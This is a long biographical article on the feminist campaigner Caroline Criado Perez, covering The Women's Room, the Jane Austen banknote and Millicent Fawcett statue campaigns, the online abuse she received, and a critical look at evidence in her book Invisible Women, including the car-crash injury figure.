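# Caroline Criado Perez: campaigner and author of Invisible Women

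## Education, journalism and the first campaign

Caroline Criado Perez is a British writer and feminist campaigner, born in Brazil in 1984. She is best known for *Invisible Women* (2019), a book about the harm caused when researchers and designers rely mostly on data about men, and for two campaigns, one that put Jane Austen on the £10 note and another that put the first statue of a woman in Parliament Square. As of December 2026, she writes a newsletter also called *Invisible Women*. In one issue, *Lean in and wear Prada* (2026), she told subscribers that a new book needed at least one more round of edits.

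Criado Perez came to feminism late, and to university later than most. She boarded at Oundle School in Northamptonshire, spent a year on a history course in London before abandoning it, and took various jobs to pay for singing lessons, hoping to become an opera singer. She then worked in digital marketing for some years. In a March 2013 interview with HuffPost UK, *Caroline Criado-Perez, The Women's Room Co-Founder, On Female Experts, Feminism And Media*, she said she had given up English, her best subject at school, because she assumed every good mark was a fluke and wanted to avoid the indignity of one day failing to come top.

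She eventually took an English literature A-level and, at 25, went to Keble College, Oxford, to study English Language and Literature. She graduated in 2012, worked that year as an editor on an information and networking site for the pharmaceutical industry, and began a master's degree in gender at the London School of Economics. According to LSE's *Media Agenda Talk* (2013), her dissertation was on the representation of women experts in the media, which was also the subject of her first campaign.

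### Cameron and the generic "he"

Criado Perez told Vincent in *Invisible Women author Caroline Criado Perez* that until 2010 she was "an anti-feminist" who took pride in not reading women. Her views changed because of an essay on language and gender she had to write at Oxford, for which she read *Feminism and Linguistic Theory* by the linguist Deborah Cameron. One section of the book discussed the generic masculine, the use of "he" to mean "he or she" and "man" to mean humankind. Grammarians had defended the usage by arguing that the pronoun doesn't indicate sex in such sentences, but Cameron pointed to studies in which people who heard these words pictured a man.

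Criado Perez tested the claim on herself and found that she did the same. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Caroline Criado Perez* (2020), she recalled that she also pictured a man when she heard "lawyer", "doctor", "professor", "writer" or "journalist". This second observation matters more for her later work. These words have no gender in English, so grammar does not explain why she pictured a man, and replacing the pronoun with "he or she" would not fully solve the problem.

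Criado Perez's account of her conversion has changed little over the years. She gave it to a careers coach's website in February 2013, six years before *Invisible Women*, in Changing People's *Caroline Criado-Perez (WeekWoman)*. That version included the same author, the same pronoun and the same point about professions. Only her vocabulary had changed when she told Frimston, in *Caroline Criado Perez, activist and writer* (2019), that she had discovered "a gender data gap in my own head". Her introspection is weak evidence about anyone else, so that part of the argument depends on the studies Cameron cited.

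She had noticed the *male default*, the habit of treating men as the standard human being and women as the exception. She was already finding examples in 2013. She told Changing People that Freud had followed Aristotle in presenting women as defective men, and that it had not occurred to him to ask instead why men had "weird growths". That April, Wikipedia editors created a sub-category for American women novelists but left the men listed simply as American novelists. She objected that this, too, treated men as the default, who needed no label.

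The *gender data gap* is the lack of data about women, or of data that separates women from men, where decisions affect both. Researchers report *sex-disaggregated data* separately for women and men to show differences between them. The male default makes the gap harder to notice, because if men can stand for everybody, a study of men doesn't seem to be missing anything.

Criado Perez gave Times Higher Education an example from cell research. Scientists exposed male and female cells to oestrogen and then to a virus, and only the female cells used the hormone to fight off the virus. The effect would have looked weaker if the scientists had combined the results, and they would have missed it if they had tested only male cells. She wondered how many treatments for women had been lost this way before anyone had tested them on people.

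### Journalism

She began her journalism on a blog, Week Woman, and later wrote most regularly for the New Statesman and the Guardian. Much of her journalism relies on counting. For example, in March 2016 she counted Britain's statues by sex for the New Statesman, which contributed to her later statue campaign.

The clearest example is *Brexit isn't just for blokes* (2017), which she wrote for The World Today, the magazine of the foreign-policy institute Chatham House. Britain had sent nine men and one woman to Brussels to negotiate its departure from the European Union. She reported that men had dominated 75 per cent of television coverage and 85 per cent of print coverage during the referendum campaign, and that men chaired the relevant parliamentary committees. She concluded that the debate had sidelined women from the day the government announced the vote. The figures are good evidence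 of who spoke, but they don't show whether a more equal mix of men and women would have argued for a different Brexit.

In a Guardian article of 5 November 2012, Criado Perez explained why she thought it matters who speaks in the media. Politicians follow the media closely, she argued, so the people whom broadcasters invite to comment have a large influence on policy, and if those people come from a narrow group, policy will suit that group. She was concerned about class as well as sex, and International Business Times reported her complaint that the media too often took "expert" to mean a white middle-class man. On the same day as the Guardian article, the New Statesman published *Finding female experts* (2012), her account of the two broadcasts that had provoked her.

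### The Women's Room

Both discussions were broadcast on Today, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme. The discussion on Monday 29 October 2012 was about a newspaper report that more girls under 16 were getting contraceptive injections without their parents' knowledge. One of the guests was Anthony Seldon, the headmaster of Wellington College, a private school. Seldon had written or edited more than 25 books on contemporary history, politics and education, but Criado Perez could find no sign in his biography of expertise in contraception or teenage girls. The next day's discussion was about breast cancer.

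In an article published within a week, Criado Perez wrote that two women had spoken on the Tuesday about their experience of the disease. The male presenter then thanked them and asked Professor Sir Mike Richards, the national cancer director, to comment on the report itself. She objected to women being asked only for personal stories while a man was asked about the science. Many retellings, including Wild Culture's *The Women's Room* (2013), are less exact and state that no woman took part on either day.

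The BBC said it had looked for a woman expert on breast cancer and had been disappointed not to find one. Criado Perez sent one tweet and within about ten minutes had the names of several specialists in breast cancer and contraception. Catherine Smith, who ran a training project for people working with vulnerable girls, suggested in exasperation that somebody should make a list. Smith had met the same problem in her own field, where the care system treated young offenders as though they were all boys. The two women launched a website, The Women's Room, in early November.

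Women registered on the site under the subjects they could speak on, whether they knew them from education or from experience, and journalists in need of a guest looked through the list. Nearly 1,000 women signed up in the first two weeks, according to Women's Media Center's *Women's Expertize Promoted on Both Sides of the Atlantic*, and there were 1,800 by March 2013, when donations of a little over £1,800 paid for a redesign. The new version had a much more detailed list of specialisms, a forum, and profile pages where women could post audio and video clips of themselves. It also had Media Watch, where users logged how programmes were doing, to praise the good ones and embarrass the rest.

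Her article asked broadcasters to look harder for women with conventional credentials and to stop ranking expertise above experience, two demands that are harder to reconcile than she implied. She argued that the breast cancer report was not technical. It weighed the distress of a diagnosis against the danger of the disease, and she thought women who had been diagnosed were the best judges of that distress. But she criticised Seldon for not knowing the subject. He had talked about the special relationship between parents and children, and she asked about girls in care homes and girls abused by their own parents.

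She reconciled the two by requiring real knowledge, "whether through experience or education". That seems a fair standard, though a busy producer will find a job title easier to check. The register followed this standard, and by March 2013 it included a sex worker, as well as a lawyer who had been through domestic abuse and a forced marriage.

### How broadcasters answered

According to the site's launch text, Radio 4 first responded that programmes had to reflect reality and that there weren't that many women experts. The BBC Academy, the corporation's training arm, emphasised confidence more. Donna Taberer, one of its managers, said in Times Higher Education's *Raising female experts' voices on radio and TV* (2013) that a woman called by a researcher often thinks of someone better suited, while a man is more likely to say yes and work it out in the taxi.

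Criado Perez largely agreed. She told Wild Culture about a woman with a doctorate in clinical psychology and ten years of research experience who still hesitated to call herself an expert, and her own experience with English had been similar. Anne Morrison, the academy's director, gave a more mundane explanation, saying that people rushing to get a programme on air go back to guests they have used before. If Morrison was right, a database would help only if those people used it.

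The BBC did act in January 2013, when its academy ran a training day for women who wanted to appear as experts. The 2,000 applications for about 30 places suggest there was no shortage of such women. The academy ran more training days and built its own databases of women experts. By late April it counted 20 projects that had come out of the training, eight of them already on air.

It is doubtful how much of this was Criado Perez's doing. Lis Howell, a professor of journalism at what was then City University London, had been writing about the lack of women experts since 2010, and from March 2012 the trade magazine Broadcast printed her students' monthly counts. Their campaign asked programmes to pledge to feature no more than three men for each woman. Sky News and Channel 4 News signed at once. The BBC declined, saying that it could not endorse campaigns because it is funded by the licence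 fee, a charge on households (Poynter, 2013). Broadcast credited its own campaign when it advertised the January training day. Applications closed on 16 November, less than a fortnight after The Women's Room opened, so planning had very probably started before the site existed.

Still, the two efforts helped each other, because Howell had figures on women interviewees while Criado Perez and Smith brought a public controversy and a list of names. City, University of London, recalls in its history of Howell's project that after an outcry over a Today item on breast cancer, the BBC needed such figures and only Howell's team had any. (It dates the item to October 2011, which appears to be off by a year.) In April 2014 Criado Perez sat on a panel at City's Women on Air conference, where news editors again promised to do better, according to MeCCSA's *The campaign to increase the number of women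 experts on TV*.

### What the counts show

Howell's monitors counted anyone a programme interviewed for their authority as an expert, including politicians and celebrities. In 2013 they found 4.4 male experts for every female expert on the flagship news programmes. Journalists replied that men held more of the authoritative jobs, which Howell found hard to dispute. Figures from professional bodies and expert-witness agencies suggested that the country had about 2.5 male experts for every female expert.

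If programmes had mirrored the professions, women would have made up about 29 per cent of their experts, but they made up under 19 per cent. If the estimate is sound, the shortage of senior women explains most of the distance from parity, but not the remaining ten or so percentage points. A list of names could at best close roughly that remaining gap.

The ratio fell to 3.2 men per woman in 2015 and 2.2 in 2021, but not steadily. On BBC News at Ten, it rose from 2.7 in 2017 to 3.1 in 2018. City St George's' *Yet another male BBC boss* (2020) reported that Today had 22 male experts and two women between 7 and 8 a.m. during one week of March 2020, though this is a small sample. A year later the ratio fell to 1.6, the best month on record, because the pandemic led programmes to interview many women who managed health services.

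The latest count covers six programmes, for one week in each month from November 2023 to April 2024. *Expert women on air 2024* (Lacroix, 2024) reports an average of 1.97 male experts for every female expert, compared with about four in 2014. The ratio on *Today* was 2.14. Channel 5 News, at 1.5, was the only programme below two.

That is a large change in ten years, but it is unknown how much The Women's Room contributed, because the monitors recorded who appeared and could not tell how producers had found them. Howell credited pressure from her own project, the broadcasters' efforts, the BBC's training and better databases of experts. She also told Press Gazette that part of the rise may reflect greater equality in other professions.

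Criado Perez's other demand, that experience should count, is harder to track in these figures because in the early years Howell's monitors left out survivors, witnesses and case studies. They would not have counted the two women who spoke about breast cancer in 2012. By 2024 Howell saw a "step change", with programmes interviewing patients and bereaved relatives about policy as well as about what had happened to them. The researchers attributed this to coverage of the infected blood scandal and the Covid inquiry. The change may account for some of the recent fall in the ratio, if the monitors now count as experts people they would once have left out.

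## The campaigns for women on banknotes and in Parliament Square

Criado Perez found her next subject in April 2013, when The Women's Room was less than six months old. That month Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, announced that Winston Churchill would replace the prison reformer Elizabeth Fry on the back of the £5 note. The monarch appears on the front of the Bank's notes, and since 1970 the Bank has put historical figures on the back. Only two of those figures had been women, Fry and Florence Nightingale, and Nightingale's note was no longer in circulation.

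On 26 April Criado Perez launched a petition, *We need women on British banknotes*. She argued that an all-male set of notes would suggest that no woman had ever done anything important enough to appear on one, and that people would absorb this message a little more each time they handled money. She thought young women already saw a similar message in Parliament, on company boards and in the media, where only one expert in five was a woman.

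She took the argument further in *Can Carney be convinced on banknote battle?* (2013), which she wrote for Channel 4 News on the day King's successor, Mark Carney, took over. According to her, a growing body of research showed that girls without role models aim lower and achieve less. She admitted that banknotes might seem trivial next to rape, but said that they "reflect and perpetuate" a culture that sets a low value on women. It is easy to accept that banknotes reflect such a culture, but to show that they perpetuate it, she would have needed evidence that new portraits change something beyond the banknotes themselves. The research on role models supports her claim only if a face on a banknote influences girls in the same way as a living scientist or politician does.

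### Merit, triviality and the Queen

King said he had chosen the right person and had not made "an artificial distinction by gender", according to IBTimes UK's *Face Value*. He added that every note already had a woman on it, the Queen. Charles Moore made the same point in the Spectator, in *If they want another woman to depict on bank notes*, claiming that it had been true since 1952. He suggested Margaret Thatcher for anyone who wanted a second woman. (The Bank first put the Queen on its notes in 1960.)

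Criado Perez called King's remark "spectacularly asinine", because the Queen was on the notes by birth and the men had been chosen for what they had done. She was right that these are different honours. King's point also depended on who was on the throne, and it stopped applying to new designs when notes with Charles III entered circulation in 2024.

The argument from merit is more serious, but the Bank had never chosen on merit alone. At the time, a candidate needed to have made a lasting contribution, be widely known, be uncontroversial and have left a portrait that would work on a note. Only the first criterion is about merit, and the second favours people whom earlier generations chose to celebrate. Criado Perez preferred Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray work helped to reveal the structure of DNA. She wanted Franklin on a note because Franklin was her main example of a brilliant woman whose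 name people don't know, but that lack of recognition would have counted against Franklin under the Bank's rules.

Helen McCarthy, a historian at Queen Mary University of London, raised a different objection in *Identity politics in your wallet* (2013). She agreed that banknotes are a form of public history and signal who belongs to the national story. But she thought it undemocratic for the governor to decide who appears on them, and she doubted that a public vote would add many women, since only two had reached the top ten of a 2002 BBC poll of great Britons. She suggested replacing famous people with a domestic servant, a handloom weaver or an ordinary soldier. A Jane Austen note doesn't answer her objection, because it still honours one exceptional person.

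Criado Perez also met people who thought the campaign was a waste of time. In Plinth's *Interview with Caroline Criado Perez*, she recalled someone asking how she could spend three months on it. She agreed that it was ridiculous, and said that needing three months to win such a tiny change was a sign of a problem. It's a good reply, but large institutions are slow to reverse decisions of every kind, and the delay doesn't show how much the change was worth.

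### From the petition to Jane Austen

Criado Perez wrote in the Guardian in 2015 that she had never suspected the Bank of bad intent, only of an oversight. After she started the petition, a lawyer contacted her to say that the decision might breach the *public sector equality duty*, which requires British public bodies, under the Equality Act 2010, to have due regard to ending discrimination and advancing equality. A solicitor, Louise Whitfield, helped her write a letter of complaint. The Bank replied that it had considered women during the selection, and it seemed to her that the Bank thought this was enough.

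Criado Perez posted a picture of the letter online and made fun of it, and the number of signatures rose sharply. When the campaigners took more than 30,000 signatures to the Bank, supporters came dressed as Emmeline Pankhurst, Amy Johnson, George Eliot and Boudica, and Criado Perez went as Rosalind Franklin. An appeal for money to take the Bank to court raised up to £13,000 in two weeks. The petition eventually reached 35,550 signatures.

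Her legal argument was narrower than the petition. In Central Banking's *Bank of England faces legal challenge over all-male banknote roster*, she said she wanted the Bank to show that it had paid due regard to equality, and wasn't asking a court to order it to put a woman on a note. Outsiders couldn't check whether it had, because the Bank kept the details of its decisions private. The Bank maintained that she had no grounds for a challenge.

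Some critics disliked this use of the law. In *We must revisit the Equality Act to stop vexatious court cases*, Callus grouped the Churchill note with the "bedroom tax" and a Home Office advertising campaign on vans, as decisions that opponents had attacked under the same section of the Act. The "due regard" requirement is vague enough to apply to almost any public decision, but it is also modest, since a public body can meet it and still decide as it likes.

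In June, 46 MPs and peers asked King to reconsider. The Bank then disclosed that it had a woman in reserve, but would not name her. On 25 June King told a committee of MPs that the woman was Jane Austen, who was "quietly waiting in the wings" for the £10 note. He thought it "extremely unlikely" that the notes would ever be without a woman, according to a Guardian report reprinted in The E-Sylum's *Protests Drive Bank of England to Jane Austen* (2013). Criado Perez was not satisfied. She said King was still talking in conditionals and she still didn't know whether the process had been fair.

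She had twice asked King for a meeting and received no answer. Carney became governor on 1 July, and two senior officials met her on 9 July. The Bank called the meeting productive in its *Statement following a meeting with Caroline Criado-Perez* (2013). On 24 July, at Jane Austen's former home in Hampshire, Carney announced that Austen would replace Charles Darwin on the £10 note. The campaign gave its legal fund to three women's charities, as the BBC's *Jane Austen to be face of the Bank of England £10 note* reported. No judge ruled on whether the Bank had breached the duty.

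Criado Perez had not asked for Austen, but she approved of a writer who made fun of the establishment and wrote about how women were trapped. The petition had demanded that the Bank reverse the Churchill decision, and the Bank did not. But she had also asked why the Bank wasn't replacing Darwin, whose note was two years older than Fry's, and Carney replaced him with Austen.

### What the campaign changed

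The Bank had picked Austen a year before the campaign began. It disclosed in reply to a freedom of information request that officials had chosen Churchill and Austen in April 2012 as "contingency characters" for future notes, according to Huffington Post UK's *Bank Of England Refuses To Name Mystery Alternatives To Jane Austen Banknote* (2013). It refused to name the two candidates they had rejected, but Huffington Post UK later identified them as Horatio Nelson and Edward Jenner, the pioneer of the smallpox vaccine. The Bank had claimed that it considered women, and these disclosures show that it considered at least one.

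Austen's status as a contingency character did not commit the Bank to using her, however. In its published answer to the petition, the Bank said that its next choice would be a chance to review the balance of "different types of contributions" and fields, and did not mention sex. Williams (2013) reported in *Jane Austen emerges as front-runner to replace Charles Darwin on £10 note* that the Bank had not decided when to change the note, even after King named Austen. Four weeks later, Carney had a design and a target of 2017. The campaign did not put Austen on the list, but it probably led the Bank to commit to using her and to set a date.

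Despite the campaign, no current banknote had a woman on the back for about four months in 2017, because the Bank withdrew Fry's note in May and did not issue Austen's until September. King had thought such a gap very unlikely.

The campaign's effect on procedure is easier to establish, because Carney said publicly what had prompted the change. In *Remarks given by Mark Carney, Governor of the Bank of England* (2013), he said that the Bank had not intended an all-male set, had listened to people's concerns, and would therefore review how it chose historical figures. In December 2013 the Bank published new rules. An advisory committee with a majority of outside experts would choose a field, the public would nominate people within it, and focus groups would discuss the candidates. The committee would then give the governor a shortlist. At every stage the Bank would review how narrowing the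 list affected equality, which is close to what Criado Perez had asked for.

The committee first used these rules for the £20 note. According to the Bank of England's *Banknote Character Advisory Committee Minutes* (2015), the public sent in 29,701 nominations for 590 eligible visual artists. At meeting after meeting, an official reminded members to think consciously about diversity, adding that the Equality Act did not require any particular outcome. The committee's first shortlist of 18 entries included five women, two of them alongside their husbands. The sculptor Barbara Hepworth was the only woman among the final five, and the note went to J.M.W. Turner.

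The £50 note later went to the mathematician Alan Turing, so one of the four current notes features a woman, the same number as before the campaign. Criado Perez's legal argument concerned process, so this result does not count as a failure of it. Her petition sought to keep women on the notes, and she did prevent the number from falling.

The next series will have no historical figures. The Bank of England consulted the public on themes in July 2025 and received more than 44,000 responses. Sixty per cent of respondents included nature among their preferred themes, and 38 per cent included historical figures. In March 2026 the Bank chose wildlife, partly because animals suit security features that people can recognise easily. In October it named a puffin, a barn owl, a bumblebee and a hedgehog. They will replace Churchill and the other historical figures over the coming years, according to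 Reuters' *Barn owls, bees, puffins and hedgehogs to feature on UK banknotes* (2026).

The Bank may also have feared argument. The Telegraph reported in June 2026 that market researchers had warned it that historical figures were "elitist" and risked causing division. The Bank replied that it had chosen the theme after a public consultation, according to Newswav's *Bank defends idea to replace banknote historical figures with dolphins and owls*. Patrick Vernon, who had campaigned for people from ethnic minorities to appear on the notes, complained in *Professor Patrick Vernon OBE On the Bank of England's Decision* that the Bank had removed people instead of broadening the choice. The Bank had never put a Black or ethnic minority figure on a note, and the new theme meant it might never need to.

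The equality duty, which Criado Perez raised in 2013, was one of the Bank's six criteria for the new theme, so her legal point has outlasted the portrait. But the Bank can meet the duty without showing any women, because using animals doesn't favour one group of people over another. The new notes will have a king on the front and will show no women.

### Abuse on Twitter

On the day of Carney's announcement, people on Twitter began threatening Criado Perez with rape and murder. At one point she was receiving about 50 such messages an hour. She later said she had been unable to eat, sleep or function normally. Twitter users also threatened Stella Creasy, a Labour MP who had supported the banknote campaign.

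At first, Twitter took no responsibility for what its users wrote. It advised people to contact the authorities and to report abuse on an online form, which was of little use to someone receiving almost a message a minute. A petition for a button to report abuse had 110,000 signatures by 2 August. The next day Tony Wang, Twitter's general manager in Britain, apologised to the women and announced that users would be able to report any tweet with one click.

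Twitter had already added the button to its iPhone app that July and planned to extend it to other devices, so the petition probably sped up a change that was under way. The button made it easier to complain but did not determine what Twitter would do with the complaints.

The Times journalist Caitlin Moran called on users to stay off Twitter on 4 August to press the company to change its policies. Criado Perez recognised the boycott as a gesture of solidarity but refused to join in, saying that nobody was going to silence her and that women needed to "shout back". She had spent nine months trying to get more women heard in public, and a day of silence would have given her abusers some of what they wanted.

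In September she complained that the Metropolitan Police had treated her badly and lost evidence. The police said the next day they had lost no evidence in the case. She deleted her Twitter account for a time.

Prosecutors charged two people and decided not to charge two other suspects. On 7 January 2014 Isabella Sorley, 23, and John Nimmo, 25, pleaded guilty to improper use of a communications network. On 24 January the court sentenced Sorley to 12 weeks in prison and Nimmo to eight. That September another court jailed Peter Nunn for 18 weeks for threatening Creasy.

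Criado Perez thought the abuse had little to do with banknotes. She argued that people attack men for something they have said or done but attack women for being visible, because some men don't like women in public life. Her request was mild, which supports her argument, since it's hard to see why anyone would feel threatened by a portrait of Jane Austen. But Sorley, who was convicted over the abuse, is a woman, which complicates the claim about men. When the BBC's Newsnight asked about this, Criado Perez said that Sorley had internalised the misogyny of the wider society. She may well be right, but her explanation is difficult to test because it fits abusers of either sex.

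In November 2013 the pressure group Liberty named Criado Perez human rights campaigner of the year for her work on the banknotes. In 2015, the year she published her first book, *Do It Like a Woman*, she became an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE) in the Queen's Birthday Honours. The honour was for services to equality and diversity, "particularly in the media", a description that fits The Women's Room better than the banknote campaign.

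### Millicent Fawcett in Parliament Square

Criado Perez got the idea for her next campaign on 8 March 2016, International Women's Day, while running through Parliament Square with her dog. The square, opposite the Houses of Parliament, had eleven statues, all of men, including Churchill and Nelson Mandela. She told Plinth that she had to stop and count because she could not believe nobody had noticed. In the New Statesman she wrote that only 2.7 per cent of the country's statues were of historical, non-royal women.

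She was also bothered by how sculptors portrayed women. She found that most female statues were allegories, often naked and always young and beautiful. She thought that statues in general give the false idea that one man changes history by himself. Both complaints later affected the design.

She asked for a statue of a suffragette in time for the centenary of the 1918 Act that first gave some British women the vote. In May 2016 the Telegraph published her open letter to Sadiq Khan, the new mayor of London, which other prominent women had also signed. Khan soon agreed to a statue but did not yet promise the site she wanted. In June she presented a petition with 74,000 signatures, which later passed 85,000. She valued online petitions mainly for the contact details, which let a campaigner ask signatories to write to an MP or attend a protest.

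In April 2017 Khan announced that the artist Gillian Wearing would make a statue of Millicent Fawcett for the square, with the approval of the prime minister, Theresa May. Criado Perez had told Wearing that she wanted a woman of middle age or older, who had done her life's work and could stand as an equal among the old men. Wearing gave the statue a tweed walking suit, because Fawcett walked a great deal, and a placard reading "Courage calls to courage everywhere". Named portraits around the base show 59 other suffrage campaigners, 55 of them women. Khan, Wearing and Criado Perez attended the unveiling on 24 April 2018. The statue was the first in the square to depict a woman and the first to be made by one.

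Fawcett was a *suffragist*, someone who sought votes for women by lawful means, while the *suffragettes* belonged to the militant wing and went to prison for it. Anyone who had signed the petition for a suffragette could fairly object that the campaign had delivered somebody else. The choice of subject changed at the June 2016 event where Criado Perez presented the petition. The Fawcett Society, a women's rights charity named after Fawcett, hosted the event, and by then Fawcett was the suggested subject. Criado Perez agreed, and she says that Wearing later made the same choice independently.

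Criado Perez rejected both the admiring view of the suffragettes, as the brave ones who won the vote, and the hostile view, as terrorists who delayed it. She told Plinth that a campaign needs some people to attract attention and others to win the public over. She thought it sexist to sort the two groups into bad girls and good girls when any woman who made political speeches was behaving badly by the standards of the time.

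This is a good reason to honour both groups, but it doesn't settle which of them should have the one statue. There was a practical case for Fawcett, because Emmeline Pankhurst, the best-known suffragette, already had a statue in the gardens beside Parliament, erected in 1930. The monument also recognises the militants. Its base includes portraits of suffragettes, and the sentence on the placard comes from what Fawcett wrote about Emily Wilding Davison, the suffragette who died after stepping in front of the king's horse at the 1913 Derby.

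## The two books and the dispute over their claims

Criado Perez's first book, *Do It Like a Woman*, came out in 2015, between the banknote campaign and the statue. It collects interviews and profiles of women from many countries in five chapters, on "doing", "speaking", "leading", "advocating" and "choosing" like a woman. She opens it with her mother, Alison, who became a nurse with Médecins Sans Frontières in her fifties.

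One of the women in the book is Asmaa Mahfouz, whose video calling on people to join her in Tahrir Square helped start Egypt's 2011 revolution. Another is Emma Norton, a solicitor at Liberty who took on the case of Anne-Marie Ellement, a Royal Military Police officer. Ellement reported in 2009 that two colleagues had raped her. The investigation led to no charges, she faced bullying and harassment, and in 2011 she took her own life. Criado Perez followed this case with figures on unprosecuted rape in the British and American armed forces.

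As in the banknote campaign, she stressed the importance of role models. She also believed that "little individual changes" do more to transform the world than great upheavals, according to The Irish Times' *Do It Like a Woman by Caroline Criado-Perez*. Prospect described her overall argument as being that many prejudices about women are false, with the women she interviewed as the evidence. One Afghan woman who flies military helicopters refutes the idea that women can't fly them, but her example doesn't explain what stops other women.

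In her New Statesman review, *Do It Like a Woman*, Rachel Holmes liked that the book was about other women. Criado Perez spent only a few pages on the abuse she had received on Twitter. Prospect's reviewer thought she had covered too many subjects to explore any of them in depth. In *Do It Like a Woman by Caroline Criado-Perez, book review*, The Independent's reviewer found the narrative meandering and complained that Criado Perez explained who David Cameron was but not what street artists' slang meant. The reviewer also expected most of the book's readers to be feminists already, and thought it was "no longer enough" to know that women can achieve great things.

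Ella Whelan wrote the most hostile review, *Do it like a woman! You know, while crying…* (2015), for the online magazine Spiked. She called the book "obsessed with the weakness of womanhood". This is an odd complaint about a book full of pilots and explorers, though many of its stories are about violence that women could not prevent.

A dispute about race had begun before the book. On 31 December 2013, Criado Perez appeared on BBC Radio 4's Woman's Hour with Reni Eddo-Lodge, a black feminist writer, who spoke about racism within feminism and argued for intersectionality. Eddo-Lodge defined this as taking into account that gender inequalities don't exist by themselves. Criado Perez agreed that white women should recognise that they get more of a hearing but added, according to The Voice, that "certain people are using intersectionality as a cloak to abuse other women".

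Eddo-Lodge wrote afterwards that Criado Perez had hijacked the discussion and made her feel somehow responsible for the abuse. Criado Perez apologised on Twitter but did not withdraw the remark. She said she had not meant to suggest that Eddo-Lodge had taken part in the abuse, and that she could have picked a better moment.

### From Atypical to Invisible Women

Chatto & Windus bought her second book under the title *Atypical* and planned to publish it in 2018. She was then finishing her master's degree at LSE, focusing on behavioural and feminist economics. The Bookseller quoted her describing the book as "a forensic examination of the myriad hidden ways in which women are excluded". The original title probably refers to heart attacks that doctors miss because they consider women's symptoms "atypical", an example she gives in the preface. The book came out in 2019 as *Invisible Women*.

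In *Invisible Women*, Criado Perez argues that the male default and the gender data gap cause each other. Because the data mostly describes men, designers, doctors and officials make products and policies that they believe are neutral but that are fitted to men. The consequences for women range from shivering in an office heated for men to dying of an undiagnosed heart attack.

In *Invisible Women*, Criado Perez says that three subjects recur in the gender data gap: the female body, women's unpaid care work, and male violence against women. She writes that the gap "is not generally malicious, or even deliberate", but she still calls the result discrimination because she judges it by its effects.

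She also uses "data" more broadly than most statisticians would, to include human experience. She therefore counts it as a data gap when all the decision-makers in a room are white, able-bodied men. This lets her argue for both better statistics and more women in positions of power.

Snow-clearing is her best example from transport. Many cities clear snow for drivers first, although women are more likely than men to walk or take public transport. She cites a Swedish study in which 79 per cent of pedestrian injuries happened in winter, and women made up 69 per cent of the people hurt in single-person incidents such as falls. These figures are good evidence that icy pavements hurt women more than men. To estimate how many injuries a city would prevent by clearing pavements first, one would also need to know how far women and men walk, and how many falls happen on uncleared pavements.

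Her medical examples include a small 2013 study of sildenafil (Viagra) as a treatment for period pain. The drug gave participants four hours of relief without side effects. The lead researcher applied for funding for a larger trial, but the funders turned him down and questioned whether period pain was a "priority public health issue", according to Science News' *‘Invisible Women’ spotlights a gaping and dangerous gender data gap*. Many promising results from small studies disappear in larger ones, so sildenafil may not work. But the funders knew what data was missing and chose not to pay for it, which fits poorly with the idea that the data gap is mostly unthinking.

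### The 47 per cent figure

The book's best-known claim is that a woman in a car crash is 47 per cent more likely than a man to suffer a serious injury. It appears on the paperback's back cover, and the Royal Society repeated it on its page about the book. Criado Perez added that the woman is 17 per cent more likely to die. She blamed car design. Women tend to be shorter, so they sit further forward to reach the pedals, which is not the standard seating position. She also argued that modern seats are too firm for women and throw them forward faster than men in rear-end collisions.

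The 47 per cent figure comes from Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall (2011), in *Vulnerability of female drivers involved in motor vehicle crashes*. They compared outcomes for male and female drivers in serious or fatal crashes, using American national crash data from 1998 to 2008. Women made up 43 per cent of the drivers, and about two thirds of the vehicles were passenger cars, according to HealthDay's *Car Crash Injury Risk Greater for Women Drivers* (2011). Among drivers wearing seat belts, a woman's odds of severe injury were 47 per cent higher than a man's in a comparable crash, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 28 to 70 per cent. Bose and colleagues also pointed to women's height and seating posture.

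The odds of an injury, which differ slightly from its probability, are the number of people who suffer it divided by the number who don't. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in every 1,000 belted men in these crashes are severely injured. Their odds are 20 to 980, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by 1.47 gives odds of 0.03 for women, which corresponds to about 29 in every 1,000. The confidence interval gives a range of 25 to 34.

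In this example a woman is 46 per cent more likely to suffer a severe injury, so "47% more likely" is close enough. If severe injuries were much more common, at 200 per 1,000 men, the same odds ratio would mean 269 per 1,000 women, an increase of only 34 per cent. The figure also applies per crash, and men are in more fatal crashes than women.

The bigger question is how much of the gap comes from car design. Women and men tend to drive different vehicles and have different crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported in *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021) that more than 20 per cent of the men in one set of American crashes were in pickups, compared with less than 5 per cent of the women. When one car hits the side or back of another, the driver of the striking car is safer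 and is more often a man.

Brumbelow and Jermakian took these differences into account in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* (2021). In front crashes, women still had 2.23 times men's odds of a moderate or worse injury, especially to the arms and legs. For serious injuries to the rest of the body, women's and men's odds were practically equal (odds ratio 0.98). They concluded that much of the remaining gap came from vehicles and crashes rather than women's bodies.

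There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. The confidence interval around 0.98 runs from 0.56 to 1.7, so the result is compatible with no difference or with one as large as 47 per cent. Brumbelow and Jermakian also adjusted for height, which makes sense if the question is whether a woman is more fragile than a man of the same size. But Criado Perez's complaint was partly that cars protect short people badly and that most short drivers are women, and adjusting for height removes some of that effect.

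The newest American estimates come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, used records of about 177,000 drivers and passengers from 22 years of crashes. They built 150 statistical models, each for one type of injury in one type of crash, and adjusted for up to 22 other factors, again including height. Women had higher odds of injury in 120 of the models, and the difference was statistically significant in 39, while men did not have significantly higher odds in any. Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern, because it would be expected to produce a few significant results in each direction.

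However, the gap narrowed as injuries became more severe. In frontal crashes, the odds ratio for women was 1.46 for injuries that were moderate or worse, 1.16 for serious or worse, 1.03 for severe or worse and 0.82 for death. Only the first was statistically significant. It is close to the book's 47 per cent, but it includes milder injuries. In rollovers, though, women also had significantly higher odds of serious injury. About 68 per cent of the people in the data had at least one relevant detail missing, which Craig and colleagues filled in statistically.

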